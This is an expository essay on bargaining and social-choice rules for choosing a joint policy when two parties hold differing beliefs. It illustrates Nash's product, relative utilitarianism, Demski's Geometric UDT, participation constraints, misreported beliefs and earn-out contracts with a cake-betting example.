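Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 selects the bet, so she and Bob would gain nothing by bargaining over whether hers should be 0.4 or 0.6. At exactly 9/11, the weights don't determine which point to pick on the edge from (27, 27) to (29, 18). Moving from the first point to the second gives Alice 2 more and Bob 9 less, and 2 × 9/11 equals 9 × 2/11, so every point on the edge has the same weighted sum.

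This matters if a member can do fairly well alone. The *disagreement point* is what each member expects to get if they reach no agreement. If Alice could get 28 without Bob, she would refuse the bet but accept (29, 18), although both maximise the weighted sum at a weight of 9/11. Critch suggests adjusting the members' utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves and each weight selects a single point. Alice and Bob could also name the point they want and write the necessary randomisation into the policy.

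### Nash's product

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome with the highest product of gains over the disagreement point. For a joint policy π, the product is

(E₁[U₁; π] − d₁) × (E₂[U₂; π] − d₂)

where dᵢ is what member *i* expects without an agreement, and only policies that leave neither member below dᵢ are considered. If Alice and Bob get nothing unless they agree, the bet scores 27 × 27 = 729. The corner at (29, 18) scores 522 and the even split scores 400. No mixture of policies does better than the bet.

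Nash derived the product from four conditions:

- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- If the members' positions are symmetric, they gain equally.
- The units in which we measure a member's utility don't matter.
- Removing options that the members would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the outcome.

To see why these conditions lead to a product, we can rescale each member's gains so that both equal 1 at the point where the product is highest. No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. If some pair (g₁, g₂) did, moving a small fraction *q* of the way towards it would raise the product by about *q*(g₁ + g₂ − 2), but the product is already at its maximum. If we now add every other pair of gains with a total of 2 or less, the enlarged set is symmetric, so its solution must be (1, 1). Removing the added pairs leaves (1, 1) available, so by the last condition it remains the solution.

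The argument uses only what each member expects, so it works just as well when those expectations rest on conflicting beliefs. It also gives the starting weights. In the original units, it shows that the Nash point maximises a weighted sum in which

w₁ : w₂ = 1/(Alice's gain) : 1/(Bob's gain)

The bet gives both members the same gain, so it corresponds to equal weights.

Suppose instead that without an agreement Alice and Bob will scramble for the cake, and the damaged cake is worth 25 to the winner. Alice is 96% sure that she would win and Bob is certain that he would lose, so the disagreement point is (24, 0). The product of their gains is now highest at (28.5, 20.25), which the machine can reach by following the policy at (29, 18) with probability 3/4 and the bet with probability 1/4. The gains are 4.5 and 20.25, and the weights are inversely proportional to them, so the ratio is 9 to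 2 and Alice's starting weight is 9/11. At that weight, the two policies and every mixture of them score the same. If the cake is red, Alice gets all of it. If it is green, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3, at which splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, and the machine splits it with probability 3/4.

Confidence about the scramble gets Alice better terms, whether or not it is justified, because it raises what she expects without a deal, but confidence about the cake's colour can get her worse ones. Suppose there is no scramble, Alice is 99% sure of red, and Bob is only 60% sure of green. She values the plain bet at 29.7, while he values it at 18, less than an even split. The Nash solution shifts some of this value to Bob. He gets all of a green cake, and if the cake is red, the machine splits it evenly with probability 3/8 and otherwise gives it all to Alice. She then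 expects about 26 and he expects 21. Her starting weight is 0.45, slightly below his, because she expects to gain more.

### Other ways to divide the gains

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that two bargainers should each get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), Alice and Bob can each gain at most 30, and the rule again selects the bet. If it is (24, 0), Alice can gain at most 6, and Bob can gain at most about 27.7 without pushing Alice below 24. Each can get 74% of their maximum gain, which leads to about (28.4, 20.5).

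*Relative utilitarianism* rescales each member's utility to run from 0 at the worst alternative to 1 at the best, then adds the results with equal weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive it from conditions close to those in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. They require the planner's ranking of lotteries to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, respect unanimity and not depend on which member holds which preferences. No planner can meet these conditions while ignoring both the list of available alternatives and preferences over unavailable ones, so they let the planner consider one or the other. A planner who may consider the list rescales utilities to the best and worst alternatives on it, while one who may consider preferences over unavailable alternatives uses the best and worst of all possible alternatives.

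The cake example illustrates the case for equal weights. Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. Always giving Alice the cake is best for her and worst for Bob, and always giving it to Bob is the reverse. A planner who ignores who is who must be indifferent between these two policies, so both rescaled utilities need the same weight.

Peitler and Schlag work with lotteries whose odds everyone accepts. We can still use their rule for joint policies by treating each policy as one alternative, because Alice and Bob agree on the odds of the machine's own random draws. Their beliefs about the colour then matter only through how much each of them likes a policy. Brandl rescales utilities in the same way but averages the beliefs first, so his group splits the cake.

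For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag keep only the alternatives that leave nobody below the disagreement point and measure each member's gain as a fraction of the largest gain among those alternatives. The table also includes an egalitarian rule, which gives both members equal gains on the common 0–30 scale.

| Rule | Outcome from (0, 0) | Outcome from (24, 0) | Alice's starting weight from (24, 0) |
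|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (27, 27) | (28.5, 20.25) | 0.818 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (27, 27) | (28.4, 20.5) | 0.818 |
| Relative utilitarian | (27, 27) | (29, 18) | 0.822 |
| Equal gains | (27, 27) | (29.7, 5.7) | 0.947 |

The first three rules nearly agree, so in this example the disagreement point matters much more than the choice among them. The egalitarian rule leaves Bob much worse off than they do, because it limits his gain to the size of Alice's, which can be at most 6. Unlike the other three, it also needs a common scale for their utilities.

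### When nobody knows the best outcome

Relative utilitarianism can be sensitive to outcomes that nobody will ever get. Suppose Alice and Bob aren't sure whether to count a banquet among the possible outcomes. Alice would value it at 150, Bob wouldn't care for it, and no available policy includes it. If the rescaling uses every possible outcome, counting the banquet means dividing Alice's utilities by 150 instead of 30. Her weight on the original scale then falls from 1/2 to 1/6, which is below 2/11, so the group chooses (18, 29) instead of the bet.

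Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, regards this as a serious practical problem, because people can often identify the worst relevant outcome but not the best. He proposes ranking acts by

U₁(f)^γ₁ × U₂(f)^γ₂

where Uᵢ(*f*) is member *i*'s subjective expected utility from act *f*, on a scale that starts at zero for that member's worst outcome. The top of the scale doesn't matter, because stretching a member's utilities multiplies the score of every act by the same number. Sprumont proves that rules of this form are the only ones that respect unanimity, are continuous, and never change their ranking when someone adds outcomes that no member finds worse than their original worst.

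The exponents γᵢ, which sum to one, may depend on the members' beliefs but not on their utilities. The theorem doesn't determine how, so a group could favour members with particular beliefs or treat everyone alike. In the cake example, any γ₁ between 2/11 and 9/11 selects the bet.

Sprumont's rule ranks acts for a society that its members can't leave. It measures each member's gains from that member's worst outcome, rather than from what that member could get alone. If Alice could get 28 without Bob, the rule would still rank the bet first, and she would turn it down.

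The product also loses information when somebody gains nothing. Sprumont compares a good treatment for one patient's disease with a good treatment for another's, where each option leaves the other patient untreated. If an excellent treatment for one disease turns out to be impossible, relative utilitarianism changes its ranking of the two options, but the product does not. However, the product is zero for both options, so it would also rank a perfect cure for one patient equal to a barely effective treatment for the other. This is not a problem if the group only needs to find the best option and at least one available option gives everyone a gain.

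### Bargaining before and after the evidence

So far, Alice and Bob have bargained before opening the box. Suppose they instead wait, find a red cake, and only then apply Nash's rule, with each getting 0 if they fail to agree. Splitting the cake gives each a utility of 20, and the product, 20 × 20 = 400, is higher than for any other division or lottery. They would also split a green cake, so each ends up with 20 by waiting, although each would have expected 27 from bargaining earlier.

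Waiting for only part of the evidence changes the weights in a less obvious way. After the friend with poor eyesight says "red", Alice expects 29.2 from the bet and Bob expects 20.8. Nash's rule still selects the bet, but the implied weight for Alice is 0.42. If they had started with equal weights and updated them on the report, her weight would be 0.74. Bargaining afresh doesn't reward Alice for having predicted the report better, and it even lowers her weight because her prospects have improved.

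The timing of bargaining can matter even when people have the same beliefs. Suppose a fair coin decides what Alice and Bob will receive, and they get nothing unless they agree. On heads, they share a plain cake worth 20 to whoever gets all of it, with smaller shares worth proportionally less. On tails, Alice gets a nut cake worth 20 to her and Bob gets biscuits worth 4 to him, with nothing to divide. If they bargain after the toss, they halve the plain cake, so beforehand Alice expects 15 and Bob expects 7. If they bargain before the toss, under Nash's rule Bob gets nine tenths of the plain cake to make up for the biscuits, and each expects 11. Alice therefore prefers to bargain after the toss, while Bob prefers to bargain before it.

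In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) examined which rules avoid such conflicts. A rule is *linear* if bargaining before a toss with known odds gives every member exactly the average of what they would get by bargaining after it. Myerson proved that a Pareto optimal linear rule must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *Concavity* is a weaker requirement, that nobody should expect less from bargaining before the toss than after it. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy concavity, Pareto optimality and a condition like Nash's about removing options. Nash's rule is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, and the nut cake example shows how it fails.

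When beliefs differ, the utilitarian rule loses this protection if its weights stay fixed, so Alice and Bob choose the bet beforehand but the split afterwards. In Myerson's setting, everyone uses the same probabilities to average the two possible bargains, whereas Alice gives the bargain over a red cake nine times the probability that Bob does. Updating the weights makes the earlier and later choices agree again.

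Real people also change their minds about fairness after uncertainty resolves. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which subjects chose between options that were fair in prospect and options that were fair in outcome. The most common pattern was to choose equal opportunity beforehand and switch to equal outcomes afterwards. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that such people may be inconsistent over time, or may be following moral rules instead of judging by consequences alone. So Alice and Bob would need to decide before opening the box whether they can bargain again afterwards.

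### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (Abram Demski, 2025) applies Nash's rule to the beliefs of a single agent. In *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent uses its prior beliefs to choose the best policy for every possible course of evidence, then follows that policy instead of choosing again with updated beliefs. Critch's imaginary decision-maker can act this way, with the starting weights as her prior. Demski worried that if a machine meant to learn what people value never updates, its prior might lead it to ignore what it finds out.

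In Demski's example, the machine assigns equal probability to people valuing rainbows and people valuing puppies, and it will be able to learn which is true within seconds of starting up. He scores filling the world with rainbows at 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies at 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis concerns only the world where it is true, the best policy is to make whatever people turn out to value, which he scores at an expected utility of 95.

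(Demski gets 95 by averaging 100 and 90.) The difficulty comes from *nosy neighbours*, which are hypotheses under which events in the other possible world also matter. Suppose that if people value rainbows, rainbows in either world count equally, and the same goes for puppies.

| Policy | Value if people want rainbows | Value if people want puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
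| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An ordinary updateless agent now makes rainbows whatever it learns about people. To prevent this, Demski treats the hypotheses as bargainers. The disagreement point is the policy π₀ that an agent would follow if it updated in the usual way. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

∏ₕ ( E[U | h; π] − E[U | h; π₀] )

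where the product runs over the hypotheses *h*. As with Alice and Bob, the agent should consider only policies under which no factor is negative. A commenter pointed out that two losses would otherwise multiply to a positive number.

In the table, ordinary updating and a fair coin toss between the first two policies both give (100, 90), and no policy improves on this for both hypotheses. The bargain therefore gives the same result as ordinary updating and rules out always making rainbows.

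Maximizing the product of gains can also favor making rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world. Suppose rainbows are easier to make in the puppy world, where they count for 150, and puppies are easier to make in the rainbow world, where they count for 120. This swap then gives (150, 120), which has the highest product of gains. People who love puppies would get rainbows, and their compensation would be puppies in a world that doesn't exist. That would be an improvement only if they really cared that much about what a machine would have done in the other world.

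The choice can still count as maximising expected utility, but with a different prior from the agent's own, which Demski calls a "fair prior". When all the gains are positive, the fair prior's probabilities are inversely proportional to the gains, after we adjust for the scale of each hypothesis's utilities. This follows from the same argument that gave Alice's and Bob's starting weights.

One commenter objected that if both hypotheses really are nosy and give both worlds equal weight, always making rainbows is correct, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this would be right if the even odds described people's actual preferences. But if the odds express uncertainty about which values are truly theirs, he wanted a guarantee that holds whichever values those are. The proposal guarantees that no hypothesis does worse than under ordinary updating, but it doesn't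 guarantee an improvement on ordinary updateless choice. People who truly want rainbows everywhere would get 200 from updateless choice and only 100 from the bargain. Demski partly conceded the objection.

Another problem arises when two hypotheses have exactly opposite utilities, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. Every permitted policy then leaves both with a gain of zero, so the product of the gains is zero even if a third hypothesis could gain a great deal. Demski adds that if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the disagreement point for all of them, and he suggests bargaining within a "winning coalition" instead.

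The result also depends on how the agent divides its beliefs into hypotheses, because splitting a hypothesis into two identical halves gives it an extra factor. Demski proposes giving each hypothesis influence in proportion to its probability. If we do this by raising each hypothesis's gain to the power of its probability, two identical halves with probability 1/4 each have the same effect as one hypothesis with probability 1/2.

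### Products and the expected-utility axioms

The proposal takes its name from Scott Garrabrant's work on *geometric rationality*, which favours weighted geometric averages across people over weighted sums. A sum requires an exchange rate between people's utilities, and anyone whose utilities we write in large enough numbers will dominate it. If we instead maximise the smallest utility, a person whose utilities we write in tiny numbers can absorb everyone's resources. A geometric average needs a zero point and a weight for each person, but no exchange rate.

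It also agrees with the two other approaches if we use the scale that makes Alice's and Bob's gains both 1 at the Nash point. On that scale, the Nash point has the highest sum, as the proof above showed, and the highest minimum, because neither can get more than 1 without the other getting less. This doesn't prove that the scale is the right one for comparing people, and someone who already has a good way to compare them might reasonably prefer to use that instead.

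However, a group that maximizes the product violates the expected-utility axioms. Suppose Alice and Bob can't divide the cake. Tossing a fair coin for it gives each an expected utility of 15, for a product of 225, while giving it to either of them makes the product zero. The group strictly prefers the toss to both of its possible results, which the axioms don't allow. Peitler and Schlag use this kind of example to prove that no planner who satisfies the axioms can always make the same choices as Nash's rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. They conclude that an arbitrator should use relative utilitarianism instead. But many people would think the toss fairer than handing the cake to Alice, so the example may equally count against applying the axioms to groups.

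Sprumont acknowledges that his rule can violate the sure-thing principle too. If a green cake would go to Bob, giving a red one to Alice scores 729 and giving it to Bob scores zero. If a green cake would go to Alice, giving her the red one scores zero and giving it to Bob scores 3 × 3 = 9. So even after opening the box and finding a red cake, the group can't decide who gets it without considering who would have gotten a green one.

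Alice and Bob can avoid these problems by using the product only once, to choose the policy and its starting weights, and then having the machine maximise the weighted sum. If the machine tosses a coin for an indivisible cake and Alice wins, maximising the product again would score handing over the cake at 0 and another toss at 225, so the machine would keep tossing and never hand over the cake. With equal weights, the weighted sum is 15 whether the machine gives the cake to Alice, gives it to Bob or tosses again, so it can follow its instructions and give Alice the cake.

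## What if members can withdraw, renegotiate or misreport?

So far, Alice and Bob could not back out once they had commissioned the machine, and the machine knew what each of them believed. But if the cake is red, the bet leaves Bob with nothing, so he has a strong reason to back out. Critch and Russell suggest that people could write more attractive contracts by making such bets explicit, but they add that this would help only if the parties were still willing to uphold the contract once they knew who had won. Members may also misreport their beliefs if the terms depend on what they report.

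### The cost of a way out

Suppose either member can walk away after seeing the cake. If either does, each gets 10, because they grab what they can and ruin the rest. Bob won't stay for less than 10 if the cake is red, and Alice won't if it is green. Economists call this kind of requirement a *participation constraint*.

The best policy that treats Alice and Bob alike gives the loser exactly 10. If a quarter of the cake is worth 10 and three quarters are worth 25, the machine can do this by giving three quarters to whoever was right about the colour and a quarter to the other. Each member then expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, less than the 27 from the plain bet but more than the 20 from an even split. A lottery that gave Alice all of a red cake half the time and otherwise split it evenly would have the same expected utilities, but Bob would withdraw whenever Alice got the whole cake.

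If leaving is worth *d* to each member, where *d* is between 0 and 20, the loser gets *d*, the winner gets 30 − *d*/2, and each expects

0.9 × (30 − d/2) + 0.1 × d = 27 − 0.35d

So the right to leave makes both members worse off beforehand, and both would choose to give it up. Each could do this by giving the machine a deposit worth 10, which they forfeit if they leave. Leaving is then worth nothing, and the plain bet is possible again.

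### How the weights respond

When Alice gets 25 and Bob gets 10, taking one unit from Alice gives Bob two. The machine will choose this division only if Alice's weight is twice Bob's, so Bob's weight after a red cake is 1/3 instead of the 0.1 it would be without the constraint.

To get the general rule, we attach a number to each participation constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier. It is zero if the member would have stayed anyway, and positive if the machine has to offer something extra to keep them. Let Mᵢ be member *i*'s weight before rescaling, which begins at the starting weight wᵢ. After each new observation oₜ, which extends the history from hₜ₋₁ to hₜ,

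Mᵢ(hₜ) = Mᵢ(hₜ₋₁) · Pᵢ(oₜ | hₜ₋₁) + λᵢ(hₜ)

The first term is the usual update by the likelihood, and λᵢ is the multiplier. After a red cake, the likelihoods alone would give Alice a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Adding a multiplier of 0.175 raises Bob's weight to 0.225, half of Alice's.

When the machine runs for many periods, Bob keeps the extra weight until later evidence or Alice's own constraint reduces it. The promise of larger shares later also gives him a reason to stay now, and Alice usually gives up less if he receives the reward over time than if he gets it all at once.

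Economists call such arrangements *recursive contracts*, because a few numbers that summarise the past are enough to determine what should happen next. Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016) survey the theory in *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*. Standard planning methods base each decision only on the current situation, which fails here because earlier promises limit what the planner may do now. Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, solved this for a wide class of problems by adding a variable that keeps track of the promises, as the weights do in the rule above.

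### Villages without courts

The same rule appears in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002), which studies how poor farming households help each other through bad harvests. No court enforces their promises to help. A household with a good harvest can refuse, but it then loses the help it could have expected later and may also lose its standing in the village.

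Households in this model have the same beliefs, so likelihoods do not affect the weights. Each possible pair of harvests has a range of relative weights at which both households would stay. If last year's weights fall within this year's range, they do not change. Otherwise, they move to the nearest end of the range. A household that gives more than it would like this year therefore has a stronger claim next year, which makes the gift partly a loan.

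Ligon and his co-authors tested the model on data from three Indian villages. If households shared all their risks, a household's consumption would follow the village total and not its own income, but in practice its own income matters too. The model explained how consumption responded to income better than either full sharing or a version in which giving in the past earned a household no later claim. It was worse at explaining who consumed most, since the wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. This is fairly good evidence that people's ability to leave shapes informal agreements, though it doesn't show what happens when their beliefs differ.

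Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability*, combine likelihood updating with the members' option to leave. In the two-member case, the planner first updates the weights by the likelihoods. The planner keeps the updated weights if both members would stay under them, and otherwise moves them to the nearest end of the range in which both would stay.

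The range limits how much a member can lose, and it also makes the group discard some of the past evidence about whose beliefs predict better. In the coin example, Alice is certain the coin lands heads 70% of the time and Bob is certain it is fair. After seventy heads in a hundred tosses, the unconstrained ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's was about 3,700 to 1, and Bob would need seventeen tails in a row to overtake her. Suppose, for simplicity, that each member leaves if their weight falls below 0.2. The ratio can then never exceed 4 to 1, and even from that limit, three tails in a row put Bob ahead.

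### Does the better forecaster still take over?

Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, showed that when everyone has the same beliefs, sufficiently patient people should share their risks fully in the long run, even though no court stops anyone from leaving. Less patient people never reach full sharing.

Patience is not enough to keep members from leaving if they disagree permanently. Under a Pareto optimal policy, the weight of the member who predicts worse goes to zero. That member may stay for a long time, confident that later evidence will support their beliefs, as the sceptic in the frozen-lake experiment did. But eventually they get so little that leaving is better. Beker and Espino report that, for a large class of differing beliefs, no arrangement that two people would both always uphold is Pareto optimal by the usual standard.

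In their model, the right to leave keeps every member's consumption above some positive level, even if that member's beliefs are wrong, so the market selection result fails. With two members whose fixed beliefs differ in certain ways, it also makes the weights settle into a pattern of ups and downs that does not depend on the starting weights they negotiated.

Beker and Espino applied the model to American share returns, which tend to continue in the same direction for a few quarters and later reverse. They assumed that one of two groups of investors is always too pessimistic about how long good times last, and that investors can't fully commit to repaying their debts. This version matched both patterns, while versions without the pessimists or without the limits on commitment did worse. But they chose the degree of pessimism to fit the initial continuation, so only the later reversal tests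 the model.

### Who gains from reopening the deal?

Members who can't leave have little reason to agree to change a Pareto optimal policy. As long as both current weights are positive, the machine is maximising a weighted sum of the members' current expected utilities, so no change can raise one member's expected utility without lowering the other's. For example, when Bob sees a red cake and asks to share it, Alice can refuse.

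Alice and Bob will both want a change only if they learn something that the instructions don't cover. Before the box is opened, they might meet the baker and both conclude that red and green are equally likely. The bet is then worth 15 to each, so they would cancel it and split the cake. If the baker convinces only Bob, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 15 to him, and any policy that is better for one of them is worse for the other.

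Reopening the deal is more harmful if Bob can threaten to leave. Suppose again that leaving gives each of them 10. That is worse for both than an even split, so after a walkout they would have good reason to negotiate again. If they then used Nash's rule, with 10 each as the disagreement point, they would split the cake evenly and Bob would get 20. Leaving would therefore be worth 20 to him, and at *d* = 20 the formula above gives each member an expected utility of 20, which removes the entire advantage of the bet. Bob gains from reopening the deal once he has seen that the cake is red, but before seeing the cake, both of them would want to rule out reopening.

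Ligon and colleagues describe a way to do so. If someone breaks the agreement, the members move to another efficient arrangement that gives that person the least they would accept. In the cake example, Bob would get 10 in the new deal and Alice 25. She can't get more than that if he is to stay, so she has no reason to improve her offer, and Bob gains nothing from his threat. This works only if both expect Alice to hold firm. If Bob thinks she will give in and share the cake equally, he will make the threat.

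### Optimism about the next round

Members can also disagree about how a renegotiation would go. Suppose Alice expects to get 25 from reopening the deal after a red cake, and Bob expects 20. No division can satisfy both, because giving Alice 25 leaves Bob with at most 10. At least one of them is too optimistic, but neither accepts the other's offer.

An example from Ali (2006) shows how this can delay an agreement. Two people have two dates on which to divide a prize, and whoever makes the offer on the second date can keep everything. Each is certain of making that offer and knows that the other is certain too. If the prize is worth only 60% as much on the second date, both insist on at least 60% of it on the first. These demands add up to 120%, so they wait.

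Yildiz proved in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* that people agree at once if their optimism lasts long enough, even though more optimism over a longer period might seem to cause more delay. Adding an earlier date to the example shows why. Both people know that they will fail to agree on the second date, so anyone who refuses an offer on the first must wait two rounds for a prize that is then worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of its present value. The two demands add up to only 72%, so the two people can agree immediately.

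Adding still earlier dates doesn't bring the delay back, because each person's optimism limits what the other can hope to win. On the date when each demands 36%, the person making the offer must give the other 36% and keeps 64%. One round earlier, the prospect of being that person is worth 0.6 × 64%, or about 38%. If each person demands that much, the prize can still cover both demands.

Delay can return if people expect to learn. In a later paper on waiting to persuade, Yildiz found that optimists may put off a settlement even without private information, because each believes that events will change the other's mind. This could be a serious problem for a joint policy, because before any evidence arrives, Alice may think that a few weeks of observations will make Bob more reasonable, while Bob thinks the same about her.

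Bets can help people agree without delay. In *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, Yildiz showed that if people can write every Pareto optimal division into a contract, immediate agreement is always one possible equilibrium, even when they are optimistic. The contract can specify what happens either way, so they don't have to wait for the evidence to settle their argument. Banning bets could therefore make it harder to reach any deal.

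### Pretending to be less sure

The machine also needs Alice's and Bob's beliefs as inputs. Suppose it gives them equal starting weights and uses whatever beliefs they report. Bob truthfully reports that green is 90% likely, but Alice, who is 90% sure of red, claims to be only 50% sure.

If the cake is red, Alice's weight is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.1, so she still gets the whole cake. If it is green, her weight is 0.5 and his is 0.9, so the machine splits the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. By her real beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27. Bob's expected utility falls from 27 to 18, which is less than he would get from an even split.

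Alice's reported probabilities for the two colours must sum to 100%, so raising one lowers the other. If Bob is truthful, she needs to report just over 20% for red to get a whole red cake, and just over 45% for green to get half of a green one. Any report between 20% and 55% for red therefore gives her 29. If she tells the truth, she puts most of her probability on red, far more than she needs to win the red cake.

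Bob can do the same. If both claim to be 50% sure, the machine splits the cake whatever its colour and each gets 20. Neither can gain by changing their own claim, as long as the machine also splits the cake when two options tie. In a better equilibrium, both claim to be exactly two-thirds sure, the machine breaks ties in favour of the bet, and each expects 27. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if either claims to be slightly less sure, the machine splits the cake for both colours.

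*Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (Anthropelos and Kardaras, 2014) studies the same temptation among financial institutions that share risks. The institutions agree to divide their risks in the way that would be efficient if all reported beliefs were true, and then each chooses what to report. An institution reports its true beliefs only if no trade with the others could improve its position. In equilibrium, the reports are false, though not wildly so, and the group loses some of the benefits of sharing. When two institutions both care very little about risk, they trade only half as much as they would if both were honest.

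An institution that is tolerant enough of risk does better in this game than under honest sharing, because it gets a better price from partners who badly want insurance. Such a member may oppose attempts to make reporting more honest. These results assume a form of utility in which a member's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on its wealth.

### Can members be made to tell the truth?

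Mechanism design is the part of economics concerned with finding rules that work well even when people pursue their own interests and have private information. One of its main results, the *revelation principle*, is that any outcome people can reach in equilibrium under some set of rules can also be reached under rules that give them no reason to lie. The machine could take honest reports and then act on the lies each member would have told. In 1979 Roger Myerson used this idea to extend Nash's bargaining theory. In his version, the members choose only among outcomes that are compatible with honest reports.

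A member may do worse by reporting her beliefs honestly. Suppose Alice is either 90% or 50% sure of red, only she knows which, and Bob considers the two equally likely. Bob is 90% sure of green, and the machine has this information. If the machine treats Alice's report as true, it carries out the bet when she says 90%, and when she says 50% it gives her all of a red cake and half of a green one. If Alice is 90% sure, she will then claim to be 50% sure.

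The machine can prevent this by making the second deal less attractive to a confident Alice. She mostly cares about what happens if the cake is red, so the most efficient way to do this is to split a red cake with probability 2/9 whenever Alice says she is unsure. A confident Alice values that deal at 27, the same as the bet, so she has no reason to lie. But an Alice who really is unsure now expects 23.9 instead of 25, while Bob expects 18.4 instead of 18. This is wasteful, because the machine could have raised Bob to 19 with the same loss to Alice by giving him more of a green cake.

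Myerson described such adjustments in 1984 using the idea of *virtual utility*. The machine still maximises a weighted sum, but it first subtracts from a person's utility some multiple of the utility of whoever is tempted to impersonate them. Here the multiple is one third. When Alice says she is unsure, the machine multiplies her utility from a red cake by 0.5 − 0.9/3 = 0.2 instead of 0.5, and her utility from a green cake by 0.5 − 0.1/3, or about 0.47. Bob's multiplier for red is 0.1, exactly half of hers, so giving her a red cake and splitting it yield the same weighted sum, and the machine can do each some of the time.

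Bhandari, writing about countries that share risks, points out that Pareto weights change over time both because the countries' beliefs differ and because they need incentives to tell the truth.

If only Alice's beliefs are hidden, the group can avoid the waste by letting her choose any policy that Bob values at 21 or more. It is in her interest to choose the one she values most, so the result is Pareto optimal whatever she believes. Whether she is confident or unsure, her choice gives her all of a red cake. If the cake is green, Bob gets all of it one time in three and they split it otherwise. Alice expects 28.3 if she is confident and 21.7 if she is unsure. Both members expect more than they would from an even split, but Bob gives up most of what he would have gained from the bet with an honest Alice.

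This method fails if Bob's beliefs are hidden too, since he can misstate them to demand more. In 1983 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar limit for trade. If a buyer and a seller each privately know what an object is worth to them, and either might value it more, then in general no voluntary procedure without outside money makes them trade exactly when the buyer values it more. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows that larger groups can do much worse. When a decision needs everyone's consent and each person privately knows what it is worth to them, the probability that they agree to an efficient proposal goes to zero as the group grows.

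A rule could be required to make honesty each member's best choice, whatever they believe about the others. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (2023) finds that only one rule meets this condition and several others, including that nobody wants to renegotiate and nobody is worse off after the event than if they had stayed out. But a rule with that last guarantee can't carry out the plain cake bet if Bob could have had 10 by staying out.

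We can compare beliefs about a cake with what happens, which we can't do with private tastes. If Alice and Bob also have money, the machine can make each of them pay the other a fine that grows with the square of their forecasting error. Suppose the fine, in units of utility, is 17 times the squared difference between the probability a member reported for red and the outcome, which is 1 for red and 0 for green. To gain 2 units from the cake, Alice must claim to be less than 55% sure, which raises her expected fine by at least 17 × 0.35² = 2.08. Both she and Bob now do better by telling the truth.

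This assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to them whoever gets the cake. The fines are also a second bet, which each expects to win, and people who dislike risk might not want such a large bet. The fines don't help with claims that nobody can test. Critch notes that Alice may exaggerate what she could get without Bob so that he offers her a higher starting weight. If they reach a deal, Bob will never find out what she could have got without him.

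### Bets that courts enforce

When one company buys another, the two sides often disagree about how well the acquired business will do. They can handle this with an *earn-out*, in which the buyer agrees to pay more later if the business reaches a stated target.

For example, suppose a firm is worth $20 million to its owner if a new product succeeds and $10 million if it fails. It would be worth $2 million more to a buyer in either case. The owner thinks success is 80% likely, so she won't sell for less than $18 million. The buyer thinks it is 20% likely, so he won't pay more than $14 million. They can't agree on a fixed price, but if he pays $11 million now and another $10 million if the product succeeds, each of them is $1 million better off whatever happens.

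Like the bet on the cake, an earn-out makes the division depend on an event the parties disagree about. It covers a single measurable event, and a court can make the loser pay. This deal would make sense even if both parties had the same beliefs, because the firm is worth more to the buyer. If the first payment were $10 million and the later one $13 million, both would expect to gain more, but the buyer would lose $1 million if the product succeeded, so part of the deal would be a pure bet.

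Matthew Cain, David Denis and Diane Denis reported in 2011 that earn-outs in American acquisitions varied widely in their size, the measures that payment depended on and the periods they covered. They concluded that the terms reflected both uncertainty about the target company's value and concern about how people would behave after the sale.

That second concern leads to many of the disputes. After the sale, the buyer runs the business and will owe more money if it does well. In a 2009 ruling on the sale of a soap brand, the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster said that an earn-out often turns a disagreement about price into a later lawsuit about the outcome. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, in 2019 for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if the company reached certain milestones. In 2024 a Delaware trial court found that Johnson & Johnson had not made the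 promised effort to reach them and awarded the sellers more than $1 billion, a decision Johnson & Johnson appealed.

Court cases over earn-outs show that enforcing the payment is not enough if one party can influence the event that triggers it, though they are a poor guide to how often earn-outs fail, because the ones that go smoothly never reach a judge. Alice and Bob's bet is safe from this problem only because neither can change the colour of the cake. If Bob could dye it green, he would be sure of winning, and Alice would be better off insisting on an even split. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case of members who keep some control after the machine starts running. Until someone solves it, members should be wary of letting large shifts in weight depend on anything that one of them can bring about.
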